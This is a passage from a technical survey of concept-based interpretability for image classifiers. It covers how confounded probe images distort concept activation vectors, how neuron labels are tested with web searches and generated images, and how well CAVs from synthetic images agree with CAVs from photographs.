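Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on photographs of skin lesions, some with an added timestamp; X-rays of children's hands, some of them brightened; and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. Since they had each image with and without the change, they could compute the true difference *f*(*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁻) for matched pairs. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's CAV was, although the classifier separated the images better.

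The choice of direction made a large difference when they tried to repair a network. They had trained VGG-16 on skin photographs in which only melanomas had timestamps, so it had learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. Its accuracy was 28% when every test image had a timestamp. They then trained it further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp direction. Accuracy on the timestamped images rose to 36% with a support vector machine's direction and to 69% with the difference of means, while accuracy on images without timestamps stayed at 80% or above. The gap was smaller in other networks. A ResNet-50, for example, improved from 51% to 68% with the support vector machine's direction and to 71% with the difference of means.

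These results do not extend to confounds. If timestamps appear only on melanoma images and the control images show other conditions, the difference of means reflects melanoma as well as the timestamp. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the images for an artifact's direction from one class, because otherwise the direction mixes the artifact with the properties that define the class.

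A classifier can reduce a confound if the sets contain enough counterexamples, such as striped things without grass and grass without stripes. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, gives less weight to a property that varies a lot within each set. In the dry grass example, with plenty of images and a noise variance of 0.1 in every direction, the direction it finds would have a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction, compared with 0.69 for the difference between the sets' means. With a noise variance of 1, its cosine would be 0.77. But if every striped image showed grass and no control image did, there would be no counterexamples, and both methods would give 0.55.

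When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of training images per group from 10 to 250, the classifiers kept improving, but the difference of means did not. They point out that if a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 support images, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to fit that image. A difference of means is thus safer for a few dozen images, and a classifier may be better for a large set in which the surroundings vary.

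### The same network probed with other images

If the images can tilt a direction this much, two collections should produce different directions for the same attribute in the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues found this in a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. CAVs fitted to ADE20k and Pascal for the same attribute had an average cosine below 0.1. Both sets of CAVs still detected the attributes well, with average scores of 92.0 for ADE20k and 88.1 for Pascal on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For "rock", the scores were 92.6 and 82.8, but the cosine between the two directions was −0.02.

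In the simple model, two perpendicular confounds bring the cosine down to 0.1 only if each contributes three times as much as the attribute. That is possible when the collections differ in many properties, but confounds may not be the whole explanation. If the CAVs came from classifiers, as in the original method, distractors and sampling error would have lowered the cosine further. Computing the difference of means for the same images would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the content of the collections.

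Explanations in words also changed with the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in each image, and listed the objects with the most weight. For the same network and the class "corn field", the list from ADE20k began with field, plant and sky, while the list from Pascal was tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. This makes the explanation more relevant to the images the network was built for, but it keeps any confounds that are common in those images.

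### Entangled directions and the choice of control images

*Explaining Explainability* shows how a confound can produce a misleading TCAV score in a case where the correct answer is known. The researchers generated images of simple shapes with various colours and textures and trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". Colour and shape were independent in one version of the dataset, but in another only triangles could be red, so every image containing a red object also contained a triangle.

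With independent colours, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score, although colour did not define the class. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, which suggests that it did not depend on the colour red to find them. The "red" direction had a high score because it also pointed partly towards triangles.

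This overlap has two possible causes. The red images all contained triangles, which would tilt the direction in any network. This network had also seen red only on triangles, so it may have learned to represent the two together. An analyst could separate these explanations by probing the same network with new images of red circles and squares.

The "red" direction also pointed away from "blue" and "green". The researchers suggest that the network has learned that an object can have only one colour, but the control images could also produce this result. A red object takes the place of one with another colour, so blue and green are rarer in the support set than in the control set. As a result, *p* − *q* is negative for these colours, and the direction tilts away from them.

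In a test on skin lesions, researchers computed CAVs for the features that doctors look for in melanoma, with 70 images per feature. The classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the control images were random, but 60–75% accurate when doctors had labelled the control images as lacking the feature.

The better accuracy was misleading, however. With these controls, the direction for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the direction for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Both CAVs were fitted to separate images with visible vessels from images without them, so the presence of vessels contributed to both directions. To find a direction for regularity, an analyst would need regular vessels in the support set and irregular ones in the control set. The dotted controls that Kim and colleagues used for "striped" serve the same purpose.

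### Accurate probes that miss their attribute

In the experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues described earlier, the mean cosine similarity between ordinary probes and probes trained only on false positives was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear together, was 0.44.

They then measured how much the ordinary probes relied on backgrounds. They took test images of 148 kinds of object, cut out the object, and placed it on a random background that did not contain it. A probe that detects horses should still recognise a horse on a beach. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on 50 images per group, where guessing would score 50%. The segmentation probes had extra information because their training included outlines of the object.

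| Probe | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Classifier, features summed over positions | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Segmentation, features summed over positions | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The probe with the lowest accuracy on ordinary images did best on images with random backgrounds, so an analyst who chose a probe by its accuracy on ordinary images would have rejected it.

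Part of the drop may come from pasting, since unnatural edges and unusual scenes can also disturb the object's features. But this can't easily explain why the segmentation probe's drop was so much smaller than the others'. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also synthesised images to match each direction, and these too suggest that backgrounds matter. The images for the classifier's "car" direction showed roads and vegetation, and those for its "boat" direction showed more water than the segmentation probe's "boat" images.

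The directions still carried some meaning. Moving a dog photograph's features along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with around 50% for most other categories. This is consistent with a tilted direction, which mixes the attribute with other things. But the test can't show how much of the 70% is due to the dogs and how much to the places where people photograph them.

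All these images were photographs from a labelled collection, and nobody had selected them because they showed a typical setting. A support set made from a short prompt may link the attribute to its surroundings even more strongly.

### Making the directions perpendicular

A shared confound also makes the directions for different attributes more similar. For example, the support sets for "beard" and "necktie" may both show almost only men. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular, but being a man contributes 1.05 to each CAV, as dry grass did to "striped". The cosine between the two CAVs is then 1.05²/2.1025, or about 0.52.

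Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, propose to remove such overlap after the network has been trained. They adjust the CAVs of many attributes together to minimise

loss = (error of the CAVs as difference-of-means directions) + α × ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

where each row of *C* is one CAV and *I* is the identity matrix. The entries of *CC*ᵀ are the cosines between the CAVs, so the second term is zero when all of them are perpendicular. The number α sets how much this matters relative to the original directions, and a further setting can put more weight on chosen pairs.

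They tested the method on photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. The CAVs became nearly perpendicular, and their average ability to detect the attributes fell only slightly, though some, such as "young", lost more. The most direct evidence comes from moving a face along the "necktie" direction in an image generator. The original direction added a moustache and glasses along with the necktie, while the adjusted one added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the image.

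Another test added timestamps to many pictures of blond people, so that a network learned to associate timestamps with blond hair. It also added white boxes to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of the others. Suppressing the original timestamp direction made the network less accurate on clean pictures, because it also removed useful information. Suppressing the adjusted direction helped with timestamped pictures and reduced accuracy on clean ones much less.

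The method requires existing labels for every attribute on every image, including the confounds. Erogullari and colleagues had labels for the boxes because they had added the boxes themselves. When an analyst gathers a support set for "striped" from text, nobody has labelled the dry grass, so there is no "dry grass" CAV to make the "striped" CAV perpendicular to.

Making CAVs perpendicular to each other doesn't necessarily remove a confound they share. If an analyst makes the smallest equal adjustment to the "beard" and "necktie" directions that leaves them perpendicular, the cosine of each with its own attribute rises only from 0.69 to 0.78. Each still has a cosine of 0.59 with the direction for men, and now has a slightly negative cosine with the other attribute.

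The method also assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. Kim and colleagues regard overlap between related attributes, such as brown and black hair, as natural. If a network represents "striped" and "zigzag" with many of the same features, forcing their directions to be perpendicular makes both less accurate.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require naming the confound. They subtract from the ordinary CAV its component along the direction of the probe trained only on false positives. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in the synthesised pictures. The method needs only images that people have confirmed to lack the attribute. But false positives can also resemble the attribute itself, as a van resembles a car, and then the subtraction removes part of what the analyst was looking for.

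## Testing whether a single unit responds to a described concept

A CAV starts from an attribute and yields a direction in feature space. Researchers often work in reverse, starting with a single unit of the network and a proposed description of it in words. A unit is a neuron, a channel or a learned feature, and its response to an image is one number, its activation. If the label "crosswalk" is right, images of crosswalks should activate the unit more than other images do. The analyst can test the label with a support set of images generated or retrieved from the label itself.

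Most labels for a unit come from looking at the images that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. These images usually share several things, so the label is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new images.

### Testing labels with a web search

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used Google Images to test labels for individual neurons. They examined the 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they gathered the photographs that activated it most and those that activated it little or not at all. A logical inference program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the objects in the first group but not those in the second.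 For one neuron, it returned "cross_walk".

A Google Images search for "cross_walk" gave 233 images. Dalal and colleagues used 186 of them to check the label, and 165 of these (88.7%) activated the neuron. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, so "cross_walk" passed, as did the labels of 19 other neurons.

The 80% rule removes labels that are plainly wrong. For example, only 3.8% of the images for "plank, casserole" activated the neuron with that label. But the rule doesn't test the neuron on images for other labels, so a neuron that responded to everything would pass with any label. The "cross_walk" neuron also responded to 28.9% of the images found for other labels, and a neuron labelled "central_reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) responded to 85% of them.

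The rule is also easier to pass than it sounds, because "activated" seems to mean any response above zero. Dalal and colleagues define activation as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but their averages are too low for that. For all 20 confirmed labels, the median response to other images is zero when fewer than half of those images activated the neuron, and above zero when more than half did.

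They held out the remaining 20% of the images for a Mann-Whitney test, because some labels may have passed the rule only by luck on the particular images used. The test also adds the comparison with other images that the rule lacked. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the label's own images rank higher than chance would explain. Of the 47 held-out images for "cross_walk", 43 activated the neuron, with an average activation of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for images found for other labels. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the usual 5% level.

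Passing the test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. The AUC is a better measure of size. It is the probability that a random image for the label activates the neuron more than a random other image does, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC values below are approximate, calculated from the test statistics that Dalal and colleagues report.

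| Label | Own images that activated the neuron | Other images that did | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | 91% | 29% | 0.89 |
| mountain, bushes | 100% | 25% | 0.88 |
| central_reservation | 98% | 85% | 0.78 |
| slope | 91% | 69% | 0.60 |
| building | 81% | 73% | 0.56 |

Only "building" failed the statistical test. "Slope" passed, although its images outranked the others only about 60% of the time. A neuron with a good AUC can still be an unreliable detector. If 5% of the photographs in a collection showed a crosswalk and the rates in the table held, only about 14% of the photographs that activated the "cross_walk" neuron would show one.

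The held-out images come from the same search as the others, so they share the same confounds. Crosswalk images nearly always show a road, and some of the other images that activated the neuron showed roads without a crosswalk. So the neuron may respond to road scenes in general, and testing this would require a control set of roads without crosswalks. Dalal and colleagues also noticed that the crosswalk images that failed to activate the neuron were mostly computer-generated, which suggests that an image's type as well as its content can affect the result. The crosswalk images and the comparison images both came from Google, so general features of Google's results should be about equally common in each group.

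In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to labels from GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the images, and from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a neuron's activations with 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, logical inference for 20 and CLIP-Dissect for 8. After the held-out test, 25, 19 and 8 remained. The researchers still prefer logical inference, partly because it produced 19 different confirmed labels, compared with 14 from GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect. Variety is a debatable criterion, since several neurons may respond to the same thing.

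### Comparing generated images with photographs

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate the test images instead. CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is a benchmark for methods that label units. To test a label, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) usually makes 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The control set consists of ordinary photographs, normally the validation images that belong to the network's training dataset. The network processes both sets, and CoSy compares the unit's activations. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations for the control images and *b*₁ to *b*ₘ those for the generated ones, the two scores are

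AUC = (number of pairs with *a*ᵢ < *b*ⱼ) / (*n* × *m*)

MAD = (mean of *b* − mean of *a*) / (standard deviation of *a*)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image, with ties counted as zero. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the mean activations for generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose the control images give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If every generated image gives 4, the AUC is 1 and the MAD is 1.9. If every generated image gives 40, the AUC is still 1 but the MAD is 30. MAD can therefore keep increasing after AUC has reached its maximum, but a few extreme activations can distort it.

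For 50 ImageNet categories, Kopf and colleagues measured how closely their generated images resembled photographs of the same category, using cosine similarity in CLIP's space. Similarity was highest for the close-up prompt (0.72) and lowest for "a painting of" (0.64). They also tested output units, each of which gives the score for one category. In four networks, generated images of a category activated its unit slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped widely.

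Output units were also tested with both correct and random labels. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the network, and random ones had 0.44 to 0.49. The MAD was at least 6.5 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. The generator's random seed made almost no difference to the AUC in a test of six categories.

CoSy can therefore identify a correct label for an output unit. But output units are trained to respond to their category in many kinds of picture, while hidden units, the ones that need labels, are not. Kopf and colleagues had no correct labels for hidden units to check the benchmark against.

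CoSy compares labelling methods on hidden units in six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which searches labelled photographs for the category that a unit separates best, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN, which captions the image regions that activate a unit, averaged only 0.44 to 0.65. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to depict, so a low score may result from poor generated images rather than a wrong label.

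### Units that respond to the generator's style

CoSy compares generated images with photographs, so any visual trait characteristic of the generator is perfectly confounded with the concept being tested. The same problem affects a CAV fitted to such sets. The prompt also adds close-up framing, which is less common among the control photographs. Generated images of a category resemble one another (average CLIP similarity 0.89) more than they resemble photographs of that category (0.72), though either a shared style or low variety could cause this.

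A wrong label can score well if the unit responds to the style of generated images. Suppose a unit's activation rises by α when an image shows what the label describes and by β when the image is generated, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Its expected MAD is α + β. If the unit responds to the generator's style (β = 2) but not to what the label describes (α = 0), the MAD is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. The unit would get the same scores for "submarine", "coffee mug" or any other irrelevant label. For comparison, the best average AUC Kopf and colleagues found for hidden units in ResNet18 was 0.93.

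If a unit responds to the generator's style, random labels will score as well as the proposed one. Kopf and colleagues showed that output units don't behave this way. For hidden units, MILAN's results give some indirect evidence. If most hidden units responded strongly to generated images as such, even poor labels would have high scores, but MILAN's scores averaged not far from 0.5. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in general, but it could explain them for particular units, since a few units that respond to style would hardly affect an average.

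An analyst can avoid the problem by using generated images as controls. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this when they tested their own labels. SemanticLens encodes the image regions that most activate a unit with CLIP, averages the resulting vectors, and assigns the label whose text vector is most similar. For the test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 40 images for every label in the vocabulary, always with the prompt "photograph of a" and the label. If *a*(*k*) is the unit's mean activation for the images of label *k*, the label's score is

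φ(*k*) = (*a*(*k*) − min *a*) / (max *a* − min *a*)

where the minimum and maximum are over all labels in the vocabulary. The label whose images activate the unit most gets 1, and the one whose images activate it least gets 0. A general response to generated images adds the same β to every *a*(*k*), so it cancels out.

Biases that the generator shows only with certain words do not cancel out. For example, PixArt puts flames in pictures of anger, so a unit that responds to fire would score well for "angry". A label such as "flame" should score even higher, but the vocabulary may not include one.

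φ has the disadvantage of being relative. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1.02 for one label and between 1.00 and 1.02 for all the others. The top label gets a perfect score although the unit barely distinguishes it from the rest. Dreyer and colleagues found a sign of this in the early layers of a ResNet50, where random labels had an average φ of about 0.5. In the last of the four layers they tested, the average for random labels was between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on the vocabulary. A φ of 0.6 would therefore be good in the last layer but unimpressive in the early ones.

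Which method does best also depends on the vocabulary. In that last layer, INVERT did best with ImageNet's category names (0.80, against 0.75 for SemanticLens and 0.71 for CLIP-Dissect). With a vocabulary of objects and their parts, SemanticLens did best (0.49), and INVERT fell to 0.28. Since all the test images are generated, φ does not measure how the unit responds to photographs.

### Labels that are too narrow

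A label that covers only part of what activates the unit can also pass these tests. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical unit that responds only to pets and is tested on six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Overlap |
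|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For a unit that responds to both dogs and cats, only the overlap singles out "pet". The share of fitting images that activate the unit, which the 80% rule for Google images measures, is also 100% for "dog" and "cat". A search for "dog" returns dogs, which all activate the unit, so the analyst never learns that cats activate it too.

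Oikarinen and colleagues developed two tests for the scores researchers use to judge labels. They start with a unit whose correct label they know and a dataset that records which images fit that label. In the missing labels test, they randomly remove about half of the positive marks, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they randomly mark other images as positive until the number of positives roughly doubles, as if the label were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They require a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The table shows how often four of the scores fell in tests on real units.

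| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of CoSy's scores detect labels that are too broad but often miss ones that are too narrow. They used the plain difference between means, whereas CoSy divides it by the standard deviation. The failures occur mainly when few images fit the label. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 10 of 10,000 images and 0 for the rest. If the label fits exactly those ten, the difference between the means is 1. If a narrower label fits only five of them, those five still average 1, and the other 9,995 images average 5/9,995, or about 0.0005. The difference therefore falls by only about 0.0005, while the overlap between the images that fit the label and those that activate the unit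 falls from 1 to 0.5.

Only five of the 18 scores passed all the tests: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. CoSy can't simply adopt one of them, because they require knowing which images in the whole collection fit the label, and a prompt shows this only for the images made from it. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests with generated images favour labels that are too specific, and that such tests should not be the only evidence.

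The same limitation applies to units that respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both cars and cats, images made from "cat" will confirm the label "cat". To discover that the unit also responds to cars, the analyst has to check which photographs in a broad collection activate it.

### Using generated images to choose the label

Some methods use generated images to find a label as well as to test it. In Describe-and-Dissect (2025), an image-to-text model describes parts of the images that activate a unit, a language model condenses the descriptions into possible labels, and a text-to-image model generates images of those labels to help choose among them. The method does this only once for each unit.

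*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns the process into a loop. It starts with ten ImageNet category names, five whose photographs activate the unit most and five chosen at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new label based on the scores so far. SDXL generates five images of it with varied camera angles and lighting, and the label's score is the unit's mean activation for those images. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more label to summarise the best three, and LINE returns the label with the highest score.

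For one unit in a scene classifier, the highest-scoring starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Its later proposals were similar to "weightlifting", such as "heavy bar" and "iron", but none scored higher, and none addressed why the unit also responded to pool tables. The loop favors the single highest-scoring label, so it can miss other things that activate a unit.

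LINE needs no control set because it only compares generated images with one another. If a unit responds to SDXL's style in general, every label's score rises equally and LINE still picks the same label. But five images per label is a small sample, and picking the best of up to 21 labels favours those whose images happened to activate the unit strongly.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the final labels on 100 units in each of six networks. Besides CoSy's scores, they used a measure that involves no generated images. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well the label fitted each photograph in a validation set, then correlated these scores with the unit's activations. Correlation is one of the measures that passed the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

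| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX.1 instead of SDXL | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE has the best average on every measure, but even its correlations are tiny. The labels describe images that activate a unit strongly, yet they predict very little of how its activation varies over ordinary photographs. SigLIP's errors may explain part of the low correlations.

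The loop also improved CoSy's scores on generated images much more than the correlation on photographs. Compared with taking the best starting label, it raised the MAD from 3.01 to 3.71 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. In three of the six networks, the starting labels had the higher correlation.

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but nearly matches LINE on correlation, and it has the highest correlation in both networks trained on scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low CoSy scores to its use of cropped images, which they believe leads to vague labels such as "various perched creatures". CoSy tends to score specific labels higher, which may also have contributed. A bug in the available code lowered the method's results on two of the six networks, so the averages understate its performance.

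### What changes with another generator

LINE and CoSy both use SDXL, so LINE may select labels that suit the benchmark's generator. To test this, Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced SDXL with FLUX.1 in LINE and left CoSy unchanged. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the MAD from 3.71 to 3.41, while the correlation stayed about the same.

Suppose photographs of gyms activate a unit at 3.0 and photographs of weightlifting at 2.8, but SDXL adds a detail to weightlifting images that raises the activation by 0.5. With SDXL, LINE chooses "weightlifting", which scores 3.3. If CoSy also uses SDXL, its new images contain the same detail and the label scores 3.3 again. If LINE instead uses FLUX.1, and FLUX.1 doesn't add the detail, LINE chooses "gym". CoSy's SDXL images then give "gym" a score of only 3.0, although it is the better label for photographs.

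The drop could also mean that FLUX.1 leads to worse labels, but then the correlation should have fallen as well. This is the main reason to attribute the drop to the shared generator. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the correlation varies so much from unit to unit that a fall of 8%, like that in the MAD, might have gone unnoticed with 600 units. In individual networks, the correlation moved in both directions, from 0.081 to 0.065 in one and from 0.057 to 0.066 in another.

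LINE keeps most of its advantage after the change of generator. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.97 to 0.67 in MAD and from 0.11 to 0.09 in AUC, and its correlation is still nearly twice as high. However, the change removes only the effects peculiar to SDXL. Zaigrajew and colleagues observe that SDXL and FLUX.1 both tend towards a stylised look. CoSy's controls are still photographs, so part of the remaining lead in AUC and MAD could come from traits shared by both generators' images. The correlation avoids this problem because it uses only photographs.

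Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by having an image-editing model remove the labelled object from a photograph and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding unit almost to zero. The original and edited photographs are close to a matched pair, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other things. It also sometimes returned an image of a different size, which may lower the activation by itself. Someone therefore has to inspect the edited images before attributing a drop in activation to the missing object.

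## Whether generated images give the same answer as real ones

An analyst who generates images for "striped" hopes that they will give the same CAV as photographs of striped things. Two studies from the Politecnico di Milano tested this by computing two CAVs for each attribute in the same network, one from generated images and one from real ones. The studies share some researchers and most of their attributes, but the earlier one reaches a fairly optimistic conclusion and the later one a more cautious one.

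### How closely the directions agree

In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) generated images from a descriptive prompt, used a model that compares images with text to help discard defective ones, and computed CAVs in networks trained on ImageNet. They used several versions of Stable Diffusion, including one they fine-tuned on a few real images. The table shows the cosine similarity between the generated and real CAVs for six of their 34 attributes.

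| Attribute | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5, fine-tuned | SDXL | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| steeple | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| taxi sign | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| striped | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| sphere | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| pen | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The three generators without fine-tuning had almost the same average agreement, but with Stable Diffusion 1.5, agreement ranged from 0.89 for "kitchen" to 0.32 for "pen". The average is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular attribute will work.

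A shortage of images can't explain the low values. Campi and colleagues also measured intra-similarity, the agreement between CAVs from different subsets of the same images, and found 0.93 for real taxi signs. If the subsets differ only by random scatter, the CAV from the whole set should have a cosine of at least 0.98 with the CAV that unlimited photographs from the same source would give. The CAVs from generated taxi signs had cosines of only 0.46 to 0.67 with the CAV from real ones, so the generated and real images probably differ systematically.

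### Fine-tuning on a few photographs

Fine-tuning raised the agreement for 27 of the 34 attributes. The gains were largest for "pen" (0.32 to 0.93) and "striped" (0.48 to 0.92). Agreement fell for "steeple" and rose only from 0.40 to 0.48 for "sphere", where SDXL Turbo did better without any real images.

Fine-tuning a generator on photographs can bring the CAV from its images closer to the CAV from the photographs without making it more accurate. The generator can learn the collection's usual backgrounds, lighting and framing along with the attribute. In the earlier example, one set of striped images shows dry grass and another shows studio backgrounds, so their CAVs have a cosine of only 0.48. If the studio images are generated and fine-tuning teaches the generator to replace the studio with dry grass, the two CAVs become almost identical, but both still have a cosine of 0.69 with the stripe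 direction.

Fine-tuning could also bring a real improvement. If the photographs had no confound and the generator learned to drop its studio backgrounds, the generated CAV would move closer to the stripe direction. The cosine with the reference CAV would rise in either case, so a rise alone can't distinguish improvement from copied confounds. The risk of copying confounds is greatest when the same photographs are used for both fine-tuning and the reference CAV, but other photographs from the same collection may share them. A fairer test would compare the fine-tuned generator's images with photographs from a different source.

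### Newer generators

Astolfi and colleagues used 41 attributes, 32 of them also in the earlier study. In two late layers of four networks, they computed each CAV as a difference of means, using the same control images for the generated and real sets. The average cosine between generated and real CAVs was 0.54 for both Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. On the 32 shared attributes, the three generators averaged between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.69 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the earlier study.

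No generator was best for every attribute. Astolfi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1 for "cloister", but 0.34 and 0.62, respectively, for "striped".

These figures come from features averaged over positions. When Astolfi and colleagues kept a separate value for each position, the averages fell to between 0.44 and 0.53. One possible reason is that generators place objects differently in the frame. *DEPICT* (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of simple shapes. The fine-tuned model put the shapes in the wrong places, although a classifier still recognised all six kinds with high accuracy.

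The shared control images can also make the two CAVs agree for reasons unrelated to the attribute. If both support sets consist of close-ups and the control images don't, both CAVs will include close-up framing. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) found that a CAV can depend strongly on the control images, which are chosen rather arbitrarily. A useful baseline would be the cosine between the real CAV for one attribute and the generated CAV for an unrelated one. If "striped" and "kitchen" reached 0.3, for example, an average of 0.54 would be much less impressive.

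### Agreement within each set

Astolfi and colleagues next tested how well two separate subsets of the same images agree as the subsets grow. Agreement rose with size for both real and generated images. Some increase is expected because Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random control images.

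At every size, the generated subsets agreed with each other more than the real ones did. Generated images of the same attribute were also more similar to each other in CLIP, with an average similarity of 0.86 for Flux, 0.88 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-Image-1, compared with 0.74 for real images. Astolfi and colleagues interpret this as a lack of variety in the generated images. The closer agreement does not show that the generated subsets are accurate, since a shared confound can also produce it.

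In the CLIP check, the average similarity between generated and real images was 0.67 to 0.71, depending on the generator, only slightly below the 0.74 among real images. The real images of an attribute all came from one source and may share its style, which would raise their similarity to each other.

### How well two sets of photographs would agree

Neither study compared two independently collected sets of real images for the same attribute. Agreement between subsets of one collection can't replace this comparison, because the subsets share the collection's confounds. A cosine of 0.59 is hard to judge without the comparison. Generated images would be about as good as new photographs if a second set of photographs also had a cosine of 0.59 with the first, but much worse if that cosine were 0.9.

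Low agreement also doesn't show which set is flawed. In the simple model of confounds, an agreement of 0.59 could come from perfect photographs and poor generated images, from the reverse, or from two equally flawed sets whose CAVs each have a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction.

Real images have confounds. *Explaining Explainability* reports that many of its photographs of hedges also showed a path or road, which affected how similar the CAVs for different attributes were.

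The closest existing measurement comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who compared CAVs learned from two collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The two CAVs for an attribute had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and the highest of the 32 attributes, "ceiling", reached only 0.27. They also labelled 123 single units once with each collection, and about half of the units got very different labels. For example, one unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

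These cosines are higher between generated images and photographs than between two collections of photographs, but they come from studies that are not directly comparable. Ramaswamy and colleagues probed a different network, and their photographs show whole scenes in which the attribute may be a small detail, whereas many of the reference images in the Milan studies show a single texture or material.

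The source of the photographs seems to matter in the Milan studies too. The table gives average cosines for attributes, grouped by the source that Astolfi and colleagues list. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Campi and colleagues, who may not have used the same source for every attribute.

| Source of the real images | Attributes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
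|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Describable Textures Dataset | 13 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Flickr Material Database | 10 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Search engines | 8 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

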